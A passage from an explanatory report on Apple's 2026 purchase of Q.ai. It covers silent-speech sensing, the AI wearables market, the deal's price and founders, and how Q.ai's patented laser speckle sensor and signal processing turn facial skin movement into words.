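# Apple's Purchase of Q.ai and the Race for AI Wearables

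## What silent speech and AI wearables are

On 29 January 2026 Apple said it had bought Q.ai, an Israeli start-up that works on reading speech from the face. Press reports put the price at between $1.6 billion and nearly $2 billion. The Financial Times, in *Apple buys Israeli start-up Q.AI for close to $2bn* (2026), presented the deal as a way to narrow Apple's gap with Meta, Google and OpenAI in building wearables for speaking to AI.

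Silent speech means words formed with the mouth, jaw and tongue without audible sound. A silent speech interface senses those words and turns them into text, commands or a synthetic voice. Researchers have built such systems for people who have lost their voices to surgery or disease, and for workplaces too loud for a microphone. More recently, they have begun fitting the sensors into ordinary earbuds and glasses, and this consumer use makes the subject interesting to Apple.

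### Four kinds of unvoiced speech

Press accounts of the purchase differ on what Q.ai's technology detects. The Reuters report *Apple acquires Israeli audio AI startup Q.ai* (Nellis, 2026) relayed Apple's description of work on whispered speech. Bloomberg's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026) referred to "silent communication". Ynetnews' *The silent breakthrough* described whispers, lip movements, "internal speech" and commands given "possibly even through thought". These are different activities, and a sensor that picks up one may be useless for another.

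Whispering uses breath but not the vocal cords, so it produces a hiss without pitch. *NasoVoce* (Rekimoto, Nishimura and Yang, 2026), a Sony study of a microphone and vibration sensor built into the nose pad of glasses, treats whispering as closely related to silent speech, but with the large advantage that speech recognition software can learn to handle it with practically no limit on vocabulary. However, somebody sitting close enough can overhear a whisper, and background noise easily drowns it out. When the Sony team tried Voice Isolation, the AirPods Pro feature that separates the wearer's voice from surrounding sound, it worked for normal speech but missed whispers entirely.

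Mouthing means moving the lips, jaw and tongue as if to say a word, but without breathing out. A microphone picks up nothing, but a camera with lip-reading software can still recover much of what is mouthed, so mouthing is not private. Rekimoto and colleagues expect this to become more of a worry as lip-reading software improves, and they suggest that users of their device cover their mouths with a hand.

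In internal articulation, a person consciously tries to say a word, and the speech organs move slightly without voicing it. MIT Media Lab's *AlterEgo*, a Q&A about a prototype that reads muscle signals from the lower face and neck, compares this to the way a new reader silently voices each word on the page. According to MIT Technology Licensing Office's *Wearable Non-Invasive Silent Speech Interface*, it can happen without exhaling and without any movement another person could detect. Electrodes on the skin can pick up the muscle activity, while an ordinary camera would record little or nothing. Q.ai's European patent, *Detection of Silent Speech* by Maizels, Barliya and colleagues (2026), claims a laser sensor for movements of the facial skin, which might detect some internal articulation.

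Here, "thought" means words that run through a person's head with no attempt to say them. The boundary between thought and internal articulation is disputed. *Can we decode phonetic features in inner speech using surface electromyography?* (Nalborczyk, Grandchamp and colleagues, 2020) used electrodes to record four facial muscles in 25 students as they said invented words aloud or imagined saying them. Half the words were made with rounded lips ("mumu") and half with spread lips ("gigi"). Software told the two classes apart about 85% of the time when the students spoke aloud, but only 47% of the time when they imagined speaking, which is no better than chance. The classes did look separable during imagined speech in two of the students.

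The AlterEgo developers had earlier reported 92% accuracy on silently voiced digits. Nalborczyk and colleagues attribute the difference partly to electrodes, because AlterEgo had seven, in positions its developers had adjusted to maximize accuracy. They also suspect that people told to articulate in their heads as if dictating would show more muscle activity than people told merely to imagine. *Inner speech and the body error theory* cites earlier studies that found slight muscle activity, and even tiny movements, during inner speech, but detecting slight activity falls far short of identifying words. On this evidence, electrodes can pick up words that somebody is deliberately half-saying but cannot reliably pick up passing thoughts.

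A sensor in the brain can pick up speech that a person only imagines. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes work with four people with severe speech impairment or paralysis who had tiny electrode arrays surgically implanted in the part of the brain that controls movement. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the researchers' system decoded sentences that two of the participants only imagined saying, and got between a quarter and a half of the words wrong. It also picked up traces of counting when participants tallied shapes on a screen, though nobody had told them to count in words. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* describes a study that used a magnetic scanner outside the skull to distinguish five imagined phrases, but such scanners are expensive and cumbersome. The claims in Q.ai's European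 patent cover sensing with light and, as an option, skin electrodes. They include no brain sensor, so they don't support the references to thought in coverage of the purchase.

| Kind | Breath | Movement | Ordinary camera | Electrodes on the skin | Brain sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whispering | Yes | Visible | Yes, with the lips in view | Yes | Probably, with implants |
| Mouthing | No | Visible | Yes, with the lips in view | Yes | Yes, with implants |
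| Internal articulation | Not needed | Almost none | Little or nothing | Yes, in prototypes | Probably, with implants |
| Thought | No | None intended | No | Not reliably | Partly, with implants |

### Ways of sensing it

Speech starts as activity in the brain, travels along nerves to the muscles, and ends as movement of the tongue, lips and jaw. *Silent Speech Interfaces in the Era of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, sorts sensors by which stage of this process they detect. Sensors close to the brain get richer information than those that only track the outside of the face, but they are less practical, and hardly anyone would wear them in daily life. Six methods matter for consumer devices.

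- Video of the lips needs only a camera, and software trained on filmed speech can cope with large vocabularies. *Lip-Siri* (2026), which proposes a competing method, points out that it becomes unreliable in poor light or when the speaker wears a mask. The camera also has to see the mouth, which is awkward for anything worn on the head.
- Electrodes perform electromyography (EMG), the measurement of the electrical activity of muscles. The signal arrives about 60 milliseconds before the movement itself, which helps a system respond quickly. Electrodes drift out of place, though, and head movement disturbs the reading.
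- Ultrasound comes in two versions. A probe under the chin can image the tongue, much as a hospital scanner images an organ. Alternatively, tiny speakers in an earbud or a spectacle frame emit sound at or beyond the upper limit of hearing, and microphones catch the echoes from the moving skin.
- Motion sensors, the kind that tell a phone which way up it is, can follow the jaw. Many different words share the same jaw movement, so the software has to guess between them from context.
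- Radio waves can detect a moving mouth without contact, and short-wavelength radar can do it through a mask. It also responds to movements that have nothing to do with speech. *Lip-Siri* uses reflected Wi-Fi signals, and its user does not have to wear or hold anything.
- Laser light is Q.ai's method. It relies on speckle, the grainy pattern that laser light forms when it reflects from a rough surface such as skin, and which changes when the surface moves.

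Xu and colleagues' table comparing sensing methods does not include laser speckle, perhaps because little published research has used it for speech. Laboratories also use other techniques, such as magnetic tracking of the tongue and MRI scans of the whole vocal tract, but mostly to study speech.

Many of these systems have a closed vocabulary, meaning they can recognise only a fixed list of words or commands. EchoSpeech, a pair of glasses that bounces ultrasound off the wearer's cheeks, recognises 31 commands. That might be enough for skipping a song, but a conversation with an AI assistant needs an open vocabulary, which has no fixed list. Rekimoto and colleagues chose whispering over silent speech for this reason.

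### AI wearables and the problem of speaking aloud

An AI wearable is a device worn on the body whose main new function is access to an AI assistant. The simplest are earbuds, which take in and play sound. Glasses without a display have microphones, speakers and usually a camera, so that the assistant can answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses are the best-known example. Glasses with a display also show a small image in front of one or both eyes. Android Authority, describing Google's plans, says such a display might show directions or the status of an Uber ride. Headsets such as Apple's Vision Pro, which cover the eyes with screens, fit the definition loosely because an assistant is only one of their uses.

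Nearly all the AI glasses now sold have no display and nothing to type on. *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (Tang, 2026) reports that 96% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 had no display, according to the market research firm Counterpoint. Counterpoint attributes this to the type being cheaper and more mature, Horne (2026) reports in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*. IDC, another research firm, uses different categories. It put second-quarter shipments at 2.49 million audio and camera glasses, 505,000 glasses with a display and 548,000 headsets, according to *IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%* (2026), a brief from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. By those figures, about five in six glasses had no display. The gap between the two firms' shares probably comes from display glasses that work as a private screen and have no assistant.

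According to Google's announcement of its glasses, *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall* (Izadi, 2026), the wearer says "Hey Google" or taps the frame, then asks for what they want. A tap can wake the assistant or take a picture, but the wearer needs their voice to specify a request, such as which restaurant to look up.

Talking to a device works well enough when the user is alone, but in an office it bothers other people. Business Report's *The next phase of AI at work?*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, describes tech workers who murmur prompts instead of typing them, and critics who compare the result to "awkward mini call centers". Speaking aloud also reduces privacy, since other passengers on a train can overhear someone dictating a message to a doctor. Xu and colleagues note that ordinary speech recognition gets sharply worse in changing noise and in rooms that echo.

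Speaking to a wearable in public can also be embarrassing. *SpeechLess* (2026) had eight people wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses for seven days. They reported feeling more noticed in public, and several began tapping the side of the frame instead of speaking. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but those who switched to tapping gave up most of the assistant's functions to avoid speaking aloud.

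Some companies already sell a partial alternative to silent speech. New Atlas' *The future of work sounds like whispering to your computer* describes $250 earbuds from Subtle, a San Francisco start-up, which says they can pick up a soft whisper or a voice in a crowd. If whispering is good enough for most people, fewer will need silent speech. Its advantage would then be limited to places where others can hear even a whisper or where the noise is too loud for any microphone, and people who mouth words in public may still attract attention.

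### How to weigh the evidence

Apple has said little about Q.ai, and most of what circulates about the purchase comes from other sources. Apple confirmed that it bought the start-up, and said Q.ai had worked on helping devices understand whispered speech and on improving audio in difficult surroundings. According to Nellis, Apple did not say how it would use the technology. Of the four kinds of speech, Apple mentioned only whispering, the most ordinary, but that does not rule out the others.

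MIT Media Lab spun AlterEgo off as a company in early 2025, and the company has since called its product a "near-telepathic wearable". UploadVR reports that experts criticised the company for passing the device off as a brain-computer interface when it senses muscle activity.

Reports based on unnamed sources come next. They are usually right about the outline but less reliable on detail, even when the outlets are careful. For example, a source told Reuters that Q.ai was valued at about $1.6 billion, while people familiar with the terms told the Financial Times it was close to $2 billion. Reports about unreleased products carry a further risk, because a company can change or drop a plan after a source has accurately described it.

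A patent is first-hand evidence only of what its inventors claimed as their invention. An examiner checks whether the idea is new and explained well enough, but applicants don't have to show that the device works on a moving bus, state its error rate or intend to sell it. Q.ai's European patent claims a sensor on an ear clip or a spectacle frame, with optional electrodes, a microphone and an in-ear speaker. Applicants routinely claim variations like these to keep competitors from building them, so the list doesn't establish what the next AirPods will include. A patent application is even weaker evidence, because it may not yet have passed an examiner.

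Commentary is the weakest evidence, even when it sounds confident. Ynetnews wrote that Q.ai's technology could dramatically improve Siri, the Apple Watch and the Vision Pro. That is a reasonable guess about where Apple might use it, but nothing in Apple's announcement supports any of the three.

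## The purchase: price, people and an earlier deal with the same founder

Apple described the deal in a few sentences. Its announcement on 29 January mentioned whispers and difficult audio but gave no price and named no product. Nellis reported that Johny Srouji, Apple's senior vice president of hardware technologies, praised the start-up for "new and creative ways to use imaging and machine learning". The word "imaging" is informative because a company can work on whispers and noisy rooms with microphones alone. It was the closest Apple came that day to confirming that Q.ai's method relies on light, as its patents describe.

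The two companies said that Q.ai's 100 employees, including the three founders, would join Apple. In *Why Apple paid billions for a company with no revenue*, CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli business daily Calcalist, expected them to go to Srouji's hardware division. That would suit a team still developing a sensor, but it gives little indication of which device might use it. Six months later, MacRumors' *Apple Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever This Year* (2026) still relied on Srouji's January statement for Apple's side.

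### What Apple paid

Every published price comes from unnamed sources or unexplained estimates. Reuters reported $1.6 billion, the Financial Times reported nearly $2 billion, and Ynetnews estimated more than $1.5 billion. The price of a start-up often includes shares that employees receive only if they stay for several years, and the figures may differ because some sources left those shares out.

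GV, the venture capital firm formerly called Google Ventures, owned part of Q.ai and presumably knew the price. GV's *Making Technology Disappear* gave no figure but called the deal the second-largest acquisition in Apple's history, after the $3 billion purchase of the headphone maker Beats in 2014. The largest known purchase between the two was Intel's smartphone modem business, for $1 billion in 2019. If GV is right, Apple paid between $1 billion and $3 billion for Q.ai, which is consistent with all the press figures. At $1.6 billion to $2 billion, Q.ai cost between half and two-thirds as much as Beats, even though it had no revenue and Beats was already selling headphones in large numbers.

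Apple's accounts allow a rough check on the price. The cash flow statement has no separate line for acquisitions, so the payment for Q.ai most likely falls under "Other" investing activities. Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the period to 28 March shows an outflow of $1,584 million under that heading over six months. Apple's *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements* show $154 million for the first three of those months. That leaves $1,430 million for the quarter in which Apple bought Q.ai, compared with $32 million in the same quarter a year earlier. The outflow fell back to about $196 million in the next quarter, according to Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the period to 27 June.

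The timing fits a very large purchase early in 2026, but the "Other" line is a net total, so money coming in from elsewhere could offset part of the cost, and unrelated payments could make the total larger. The $1,430 million is also below the lowest of the three press figures, perhaps because Apple paid partly in shares or deferred some of the cash. The accounts make a price of over a billion dollars more believable, but they don't show whether it was $1.6 billion or $2 billion.

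Either sum is small for Apple. Its operations brought in $82.6 billion in cash during those six months, so $2 billion is less than five days' worth.

For a company of 100 people, the price is $16 million to $20 million per employee, but sources disagree on the headcount. Startup Nation Central (2024), which keeps a database of Israeli start-ups, lists 263 employees, and Globes' *Q.ai founders, employees share $1b from Apple exit* gives 270. The figure of 100 is safer because the companies themselves supplied it, but using either of the higher counts would cut the price per employee by more than half.

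| Reported price | Source | Per employee, if 100 | Per employee, if 263 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1.5 billion | Ynetnews | More than $15 million | More than $5.7 million |
| About $1.6 billion | Nellis | About $16 million | About $6.1 million |
| Close to $2 billion | Financial Times | Just under $20 million | Just under $7.6 million |

These figures overstate what Apple paid for the people, since it also got the patents and whatever prototypes Q.ai had built.

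### The founders and their backers

Aviad Maizels, Yonatan Wexler and Avi Barliya founded Q.ai in 2022 in Ramat Gan, next to Tel Aviv. Maizels, the chief executive, had co-founded PrimeSense, a 3D-sensor maker that Apple bought in 2013. He started Q.ai shortly after leaving Apple, according to CTech's *Apple acquires secretive Israeli AI startup Q.ai for $1.5 billion*.

Wexler, the chief technology officer, came from OrCam, an Israeli company that makes wearable cameras for people with poor sight. He has won the Marr Prize, a leading award in computer vision. Barliya had worked on self-driving systems and on a lunar spacecraft for the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL. The founders were best known for their work in cameras, sensors and machine learning rather than speech recognition, which fits a company that tries to read speech by looking at the face.

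Eden Shochat, a partner at the Israeli fund Aleph and one of their first investors, came across the new company by accident when his colleagues noticed it in Israel's company registry. He was a friend of Maizels, who had avoided asking him for money in case the venture failed. Shochat went to see the prototype and, according to Globes' *Q.ai*, described it as "Messy. Early. But there was signal." He asked a signal-processing engineer whether the design could work, and then invested.

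GV and Aleph led the seed round in 2022, and Kleiner Perkins and Spark Capital led the Series A in 2023. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the army drafted about 30% of the staff, and for months air-raid alarms interrupted the weekly meetings with investors. GV wrote that this slowed the team less than the firm had expected.

Q.ai worked in near-total secrecy. It never formally announced its existence or recruited publicly, and Aleph had not disclosed its investment when Apple bought the company. As a result, nearly all the public praise for the technology comes from people who made money on the sale. The claim in the title of CTech's *We sped research that should have taken 20 years* is Wexler's. Shochat wrote that his first look at Q.ai's work left him as incredulous as PrimeSense's 2009 demonstration had, and that Apple would not yet let him say what Q.ai had built. They may well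 be right, but neither offered a test result that an outsider could check.

Reports also differ on how much money the company raised. Globes first gave $25 million, citing the financial database PitchBook, which recorded a single round in 2023 at a valuation of $53.4 million. Three days later the newspaper published an estimate of about $100 million, and CTech gave the same figure. The larger sum is more plausible, because GV describes two rounds and PitchBook seems to have missed one.

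The missing round also casts doubt on Globes' estimate that founders and staff would share about $1 billion. According to PitchBook, investors bought 45.8% of the company in the round it recorded. The remaining 54.2% would be worth just over $1 billion in a $2 billion sale, which is presumably how Globes got its figure. A second round would have given investors a larger share and left less for founders and staff.

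### Why the company was for sale

According to Globes, the founders had tried to raise another $200 million, but investors turned them down because the sum was too large for a company without sales. The founders then hired an investment house to look for a buyer. CTech reported only that Q.ai had recently explored raising more capital. In his account, Shochat doesn't mention the failed round and describes the sale as a way to bring the technology to a billion users.

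If Q.ai's sensor works, it could be worth far more to Apple than to the investors who refused $200 million for the company, which Apple then valued at eight to ten times as much. Those investors would have been betting on Q.ai to build a device, manufacture it and find customers, whereas Apple already has the factories and the customers.

The Financial Times's view that Apple bought Q.ai to catch up with its rivals in AI wearables is reasonable, but Apple itself gave no reason for the purchase. If Globes is right, Q.ai's need for money strongly influenced the timing. Apple is unlikely to have spent more than a billion dollars on something it had no use for, but it may have been taking an opportunity rather than carrying out a long-prepared plan for new devices.

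CTech read the deal differently. It noted that many observers had expected Apple to buy a large AI company to catch up with its rivals, but that Apple had instead added to its strength in hardware and audio. Apple's statement fits this reading better. Picking out a wearer's voice in a noisy street would improve the AirPods that people already own, even if Apple never sold a new kind of device.

### PrimeSense and Face ID

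Many commentators expect Q.ai's work to end up in an Apple product because of PrimeSense. Its sensor projected a pattern of invisible near-infrared light onto the objects in front of it. A camera recorded how the pattern shifted on nearer and farther surfaces, and a chip calculated the distance to each point from those shifts. Microsoft used the technology in Kinect, a 2010 Xbox console accessory that let players control games by moving their bodies.

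Apple bought PrimeSense in November 2013 for about $360 million, less than a quarter of the lowest price reported for Q.ai. In 2017, Apple released the iPhone X with Face ID, which unlocks the phone by projecting infrared dots onto the owner's face and measuring its shape. GV describes PrimeSense's technology as the foundation of Face ID and Apple's depth cameras.

Apple once bought another sensor company, PrimeSense, from Maizels, kept the work going for four years without showing the public much, and then put the result into its most important product. PrimeSense's sensor tracked whole bodies across a living room, but Apple made its successor small enough to fit at the top of a phone and used it to recognise one face at arm's length. Q.ai's sensor could likewise end up doing something other than reading silent speech.

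The PrimeSense deal is a much weaker guide to timing. The same four-year gap would put Q.ai's technology in a product in early 2030, but the wait could be longer or shorter. It could be longer because Q.ai had no product on the market. PrimeSense was eight years old when Apple bought it, and Microsoft had been selling Kinect for three years, so Apple knew that the sensor worked in ordinary homes and that factories could make it in large numbers. However, Apple now has years of experience with small infrared projectors and cameras, and Q.ai's patents already describe headphones and glasses, so the hardware may need less shrinking, which could shorten the wait.

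Apple's other large purchases don't narrow the range much. Beats already ran a music streaming service when Apple bought it, and Apple Music followed about a year later. Apple agreed to buy Intel's modem business in 2019 but did not sell a phone with a modem of its own design until 2025. Using PrimeSense as a precedent also introduces selection bias, because people remember it for leading to something famous and overlook the many companies Apple bought whose work never visibly reached a product.

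Q.ai's investors have hinted at a shorter wait. Shochat told readers they would find out "soon enough" what the company had built, and GV wrote that "we may find out very soon" what happens when computers fade into daily life. Neither gave a date, and both had reason to sound hopeful because they were celebrating a sale.

### Sonera and Apple's smaller deals

Apple usually buys small companies and says nothing about it. Many of its recent purchases became public only because the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to report certain acquisitions, which the European Commission lists on its website. Bloomberg called Q.ai one of Apple's few notable takeovers of recent years. A more typical purchase is invrs.io, a one-person company working on AI-guided design of optical components. MacRumors' *Apple's Next Acquisition Revealed* (2026) found it listed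 on the Commission's site in February.

In some of these deals, Apple hires staff and licenses technology without buying the company. In June 2026 it agreed such terms with Huxe, an audio AI start-up founded by three former developers of Google's NotebookLM. *Apple holt sich Team und Technik des KI-Startups Huxe* (Bergmann, 2026) reports that Apple got the right to offer jobs to certain employees and a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's intellectual property. *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers* (Mendes, 2026) counts it as at least the fourth AI-related Apple deal disclosed that year. The Q.ai purchase differs from the others because Apple took over the whole company and had a senior executive praise it in public.

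The most relevant of the smaller deals was for Sonera, a Californian start-up that makes magnetic sensors on chips. According to Pulse 2.0's *Apple Acquires Sonera To Expand Brain Imaging, Health And Accessibility Technology*, Nishita Deka and Dominic Labanowski founded it in 2018 while students at Berkeley, and it had raised $11 million by 2023. Apple did not announce the deal, but the Commission published it on 8 September 2026. iClarified's *Apple Acquires Neural Sensor Startup Sonera [Report]* (2026) dates Apple's filing to 8 May and reports that Apple bought certain assets through a subsidiary and offered jobs to some staff.

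Active muscles and nerves carry small electric currents, and every current produces a magnetic field. Electrodes detect the electrical activity but normally have to touch the skin. MacRumors' *Apple Acquires Startup Working on 'Breakthrough Sensing Technology'* (2026) reported that Sonera said its sensor could detect the magnetic fields without direct contact. These fields are millions of times weaker than the Earth's, so measuring them has usually required bulky equipment in shielded rooms. A chip that could measure them in everyday surroundings would be a considerable advance.

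Such a sensor might in principle read the muscles used in speaking, which would give Apple a second route to silent speech without the problem of electrodes drifting out of place. This is speculation. Pulse 2.0 lists health monitoring, accessibility, prosthetics and brain-computer interfaces as possible uses for Sonera's technology, but not speech, and Apple has not linked Sonera to Q.ai. Within a few months in 2026, Apple acquired two ways of sensing the body's small signals, one using light and the other magnetism.

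## How Q.ai's sensor and software turn skin movement into words

Q.ai worked in secret, so its patent documents are the fullest account of its method. The most detailed is a US patent application, *Speech Transcription from Facial Skin Movements* (2023), which describes the process from the laser to the finished sentence. The European patent by Maizels and colleagues covers the sensor. The European Patent Office granted it on 13 May 2026, more than three months after Apple announced the purchase.

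A laser lights spots on the wearer's cheek, a camera films the reflections, which flicker as the skin moves, and a neural network turns the flicker into words. The documents describe several versions of most parts, and their numbers are sometimes inconsistent between passages.

### Why laser light reveals tiny movements

A laser gives off coherent light, meaning that its waves have almost exactly one length and stay in step with each other, unlike the mix of wavelengths from a lamp. Even smooth-looking skin is full of bumps and hollows on the scale of a light wave, and light bouncing off a hollow travels slightly farther to the sensor than light bouncing off a bump. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other and make a bright grain, while waves that arrive out of step cancel and leave a dark one. This grainy pattern, called speckle, is also visible in the dot of a laser pointer on a wall.

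Two waves of infrared light, each with a wavelength of 0.85 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), make a bright point on the sensor when they arrive in step. If one of the bumps that reflected them rises by a quarter of a wavelength, or about 0.2 micrometres, its light travels that much less on the way in and again on the way out. The path is now half a wavelength shorter, so the crests of one wave meet the troughs of the other and the point goes dark. A human hair is a few hundred times thicker than this movement.

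In reality, waves from a great many bumps overlap at each point. If wave k has strength a_k and phase φ_k (its position in the cycle from one crest to the next), the brightness at that point is:

I = |Σ a_k e^(iφ_k)|²

The formula adds up the waves, taking their phases into account, and squares the size of the total. If a whole patch of skin moves straight towards the sensor, every phase changes by about the same amount and the brightness hardly changes. If the skin tilts, slides or stretches, the phases change by different amounts and so the speckle changes. Skin over a working muscle does all of these at once.

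Tilting the skin has an especially large effect because the resulting shift in the speckle grows with distance from the skin. On a sensor with no lens, 1 cm from the skin, a tilt of a tenth of a degree shifts the speckle by about 35 micrometres, many times the width of a pixel on a typical camera chip. Q.ai's sensor has a lens, so the actual shift would depend on how the lens is focused.

WARF, which licenses inventions from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says a cheap ordinary camera can detect movements only down to a millimetre or a centimetre, while a speckle technique it describes can track movements of 10 to 100 micrometres. This difference explains why a lip-reading camera needs to see the mouth, while Q.ai can aim its sensor at the cheek, where speaking moves the skin much less.

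According to WARF, earlier speckle methods could follow only a single rigid object, and a cheek is not rigid. Q.ai's design largely avoids this problem. It divides the cheek into small spots, and in the processing that the inventors describe in most detail, the software records how the brightness of each spot changes without calculating how far or in which direction the skin moved. A neural network learns which changes go with which words.

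Such a sensitive sensor also picks up movements unrelated to speech. Maizels and colleagues note that researchers had already used speckle to measure the pulse, so a heartbeat will appear in the signal. Chewing, walking and a slipping earpiece would probably disturb it much more. Q.ai's filings mention filtering out movement from other physical activity, but this would be hard while the wearer is jogging or eating.

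### An ear clip, a pair of glasses or an AirPod

The main drawing in the patents shows a clip that hooks over the ear, with an earphone attached. A short arm holds a small optical head near the cheek, where a microphone might otherwise go. The head contains a laser and a camera chip. It splits the laser light into several beams that make a grid of spots on the skin.

The broadest claim in the European patent requires a bracket that fits the ear, a source of coherent light, an array of sensors that detects the speckle, and circuitry that turns the signal into speech output. Narrower claims also require the sensing head to sit at least 5 mm from the skin, the spots of light to cover at least 1 cm², and the field of view to be at least 60° wide. Because nothing has to touch the cheek, the wearer avoids the problem of electrodes coming loose, but the sensing head still has to point at the right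 place.

These minimum figures aren't quite consistent. A sensor pointed straight at the skin from 5 mm away, with a 60° field of view, covers a circle about 6 mm across, or roughly a quarter of a square centimetre. It would have to be about 1 cm away to cover a full square centimetre, and at 2 cm it would cover just over 4 cm², about the largest area the US application mentions. A practical earpiece would therefore probably hold its sensor one or two centimetres from the face, or point it at the cheek from the side, which spreads the view over more skin.

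The device has to monitor several spots because different sounds use different muscles. *Speech Transcription from Facial Skin Movements* lists six: the cheek above the mouth, the cheek below the mouth, the high cheek, the back of the cheek, the middle of the jaw and the chin. The software ranks the spots by how much each one reduces the word error rate, so a device with only enough computing power for three can use the best three. One earpiece could hardly monitor all six, because a 4 cm² square is only 2 cm on each side and an adult's chin is much farther than that from the back of the cheek.

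The inventors also describe other places to put the sensor:

- On a spectacle frame, the ear clip joins the arm of the glasses. Electrodes can touch the nose and temples to measure muscle activity, and additional optical heads can watch other areas, including around the eyes.
- Inside the stem of wireless headphones "such as AirPods", the sensor sits slightly farther from the skin and usually has a narrower view.
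- In a smartphone, it works while the user holds the phone close to the face.

The application mentioned AirPods in July 2023, two and a half years before the purchase, probably because they were the best-known headphones with stems. Still, the mention shows that Q.ai's engineers had considered the shape. The narrower view wouldn't exclude such a device from the European patent, because the broadest claim sets no minimum angle. But with fewer parts of the face to read, the stem version would probably recognise words less well than the version with an arm.

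An earbud that reads silent speech must also still play audio. Wexler's *Earbud with Facial Micromovement Detection Capabilities* describes a single housing with a speaker, a light source and a light detector that all operate at the same time. A wearer could then mouth a reply during a phone call while still hearing the other person.

The optional microphone lets the device also work as an ordinary headset and can help with setup. The wearer says certain words aloud, the software compares the sound with the optical signal, and the device may then prompt the wearer to move the sensor to a better position.

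### Idle and active modes

Running a laser, a fast camera and a processor all day would drain a small battery, so the device spends most of its time idling. While idling, it takes about 20 pictures a second and checks them only for signs that the wearer is about to speak. When it finds one, it raises the rate to between 100 and 200 pictures a second and starts decoding. Maizels and colleagues also describe saving power by switching on only some of the light sources.

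The device can wake in response to a button press, a hand near the sensor, a command from a phone app, a slightly open mouth, a set sequence of tongue movements or a blink. Blinking seems a poor trigger, since people blink many times a minute and would keep the device awake almost constantly. *Facial movements wake up wearable* (2024), a US patent on waking the device, claims a more practical method, in which a processor wakes when it detects movement in the cheek.

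The device could miss the beginning of a word when it switches modes, because at 20 pictures a second it photographs the face only once every 50 milliseconds. Q.ai's inventors estimate that the facial muscles begin preparing to speak between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds before a person makes a sound, which leaves time for two to ten pictures. If the software can recognise that preparation, it can speed up the camera before the word starts, but if it needs several pictures to do so, a short command such as "stop" may be partly over before the switch.

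### From 1.5 million pixels to one number

During active capture, each picture contains about 1.5 million pixels, nearly all of them useless. The camera's shutter stays open for only about 1/4000 of a second, so the laser spots show up while the rest of the face stays black. The software finds a laser spot and cuts out the area around it, which leaves about 18,000 pixels. It sets a brightness threshold to remove noise, then keeps only the middle of the spot, out to a third of its radius. This is a ninth of the area, or about 2,000 pixels. The software then records their average brightness as a single number.

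The 2023 application gives 500 pictures a second as an example camera speed for this part of the process. The table shows how many values the device would have to handle for one spot at that speed and at the 200 a second given elsewhere.

| Stage | Values per picture | Per second at 200 pictures | Per second at 500 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 1,500,000 | 300 million | 750 million |
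| Cropped to the laser spot | 18,000 | 3.6 million | 9 million |
| Middle of the spot | 2,000 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Average brightness | 1 | 200 | 500 |

At one byte per pixel, sending the full pictures at the higher speed would take six billion bits a second, while a Bluetooth link carries a few million. The 500 brightness values would take only about 4,000 bits a second, and following six spots would take 24,000. The inventors therefore suggest doing the reduction in hardware on or beside the camera chip, so that the full pictures never have to travel through the rest of the device.

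Averaging a spot's brightness loses a lot of information. The spot can become brighter when the skin tilts in either of two opposite directions, so one number can't give the direction of the movement. Averaging also weakens the signal, because bright and dark grains offset each other. The average brightness typically varies by one divided by the square root of the number of independent grains in the middle of the spot, which is about 10% for 100 grains and 50% for four. The inventors mention tracking particular speckle patterns as an alternative, which might preserve more information but would need more computing.

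The documents give different speeds for the camera. *Facial movements wake up wearable* gives 100 to 200 pictures a second. *Speech detection from facial skin movements* (2025), another US patent on the same design, gives fewer than 200 in its summary, or between 60 and 140, but later repeats the example of 500. The lower figures are more believable for a product. People speak at roughly five syllables a second, so even 100 pictures a second would provide about 20 for each syllable, and a slower camera uses less power. The 500 figure may come from a laboratory set-up, because the same passage refers to a green laser, which would put visible green dots on the wearer's face.

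### Fourteen measurements every hundredth of a second

Each spot now produces a wavy line of brightness over time. The software cuts the line into overlapping windows, each 27 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. It also splits the line into a slow part, x_low, and a fast part, x_high. The slow part probably follows larger movements such as the jaw opening, while the fast part picks up quicker twitches and vibrations.

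For each window, the software calculates five measurements from the way the signal changes over time. In these formulas, n is the number of brightness values in the window:

- The mean square of the slow part: (1/n) Σ x_low[i]²
- The mean of the slow part: (1/n) Σ x_low[i]
- The mean square of the fast part: (1/n) Σ x_high[i]²
- The mean size of the fast part, ignoring plus and minus signs: (1/n) Σ |x_high[i]|
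- The zero-crossing rate of the fast part, ZCR(x_high), which is how often it changes between positive and negative

Suppose the fast part of a window contains the values 2, −1, 1 and −2. Their plain average is zero, the same as if nothing were moving. But their mean square is 2.5, their mean size is 1.5, and the signal changes sign at every step, which together show a strong, rapid wobble.

The other nine measurements describe the signal's strength at different frequencies. The software calculates them with a 16-point Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of 16 values into waves that repeat at different rates. Sixteen values give nine distinct strengths, which at 500 pictures a second correspond to frequencies from 0 to 250 cycles a second, in steps of about 31.

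This method makes sense only with the fast camera. At 500 pictures a second, a 27-millisecond window contains 13 or 14 values, and adding a few zeros brings the total to the 16 that the transform needs. At 100 pictures a second, the window would contain two or three values, too few to yield 14 useful measurements. The design that Q.ai claimed most often uses the slower camera, so it would need longer windows or different measurements.

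The software then rescales each measurement to have an average of zero and a typical spread of one, so that measurements with large values don't outweigh those with small values. With a new window every hundredth of a second, each spot produces 1,400 measurements a second. That is nearly three times as many as the 500 brightness values they came from, because the windows overlap, but still about half a million times fewer than the camera's original pixels.

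### Turning measurements into sentences

Q.ai's application describes two neural networks, one that picks a word or phrase from a fixed list and one that writes out whole sentences. Both begin with an encoder, which converts the stream of measurements into a more compact description of how the face moved.

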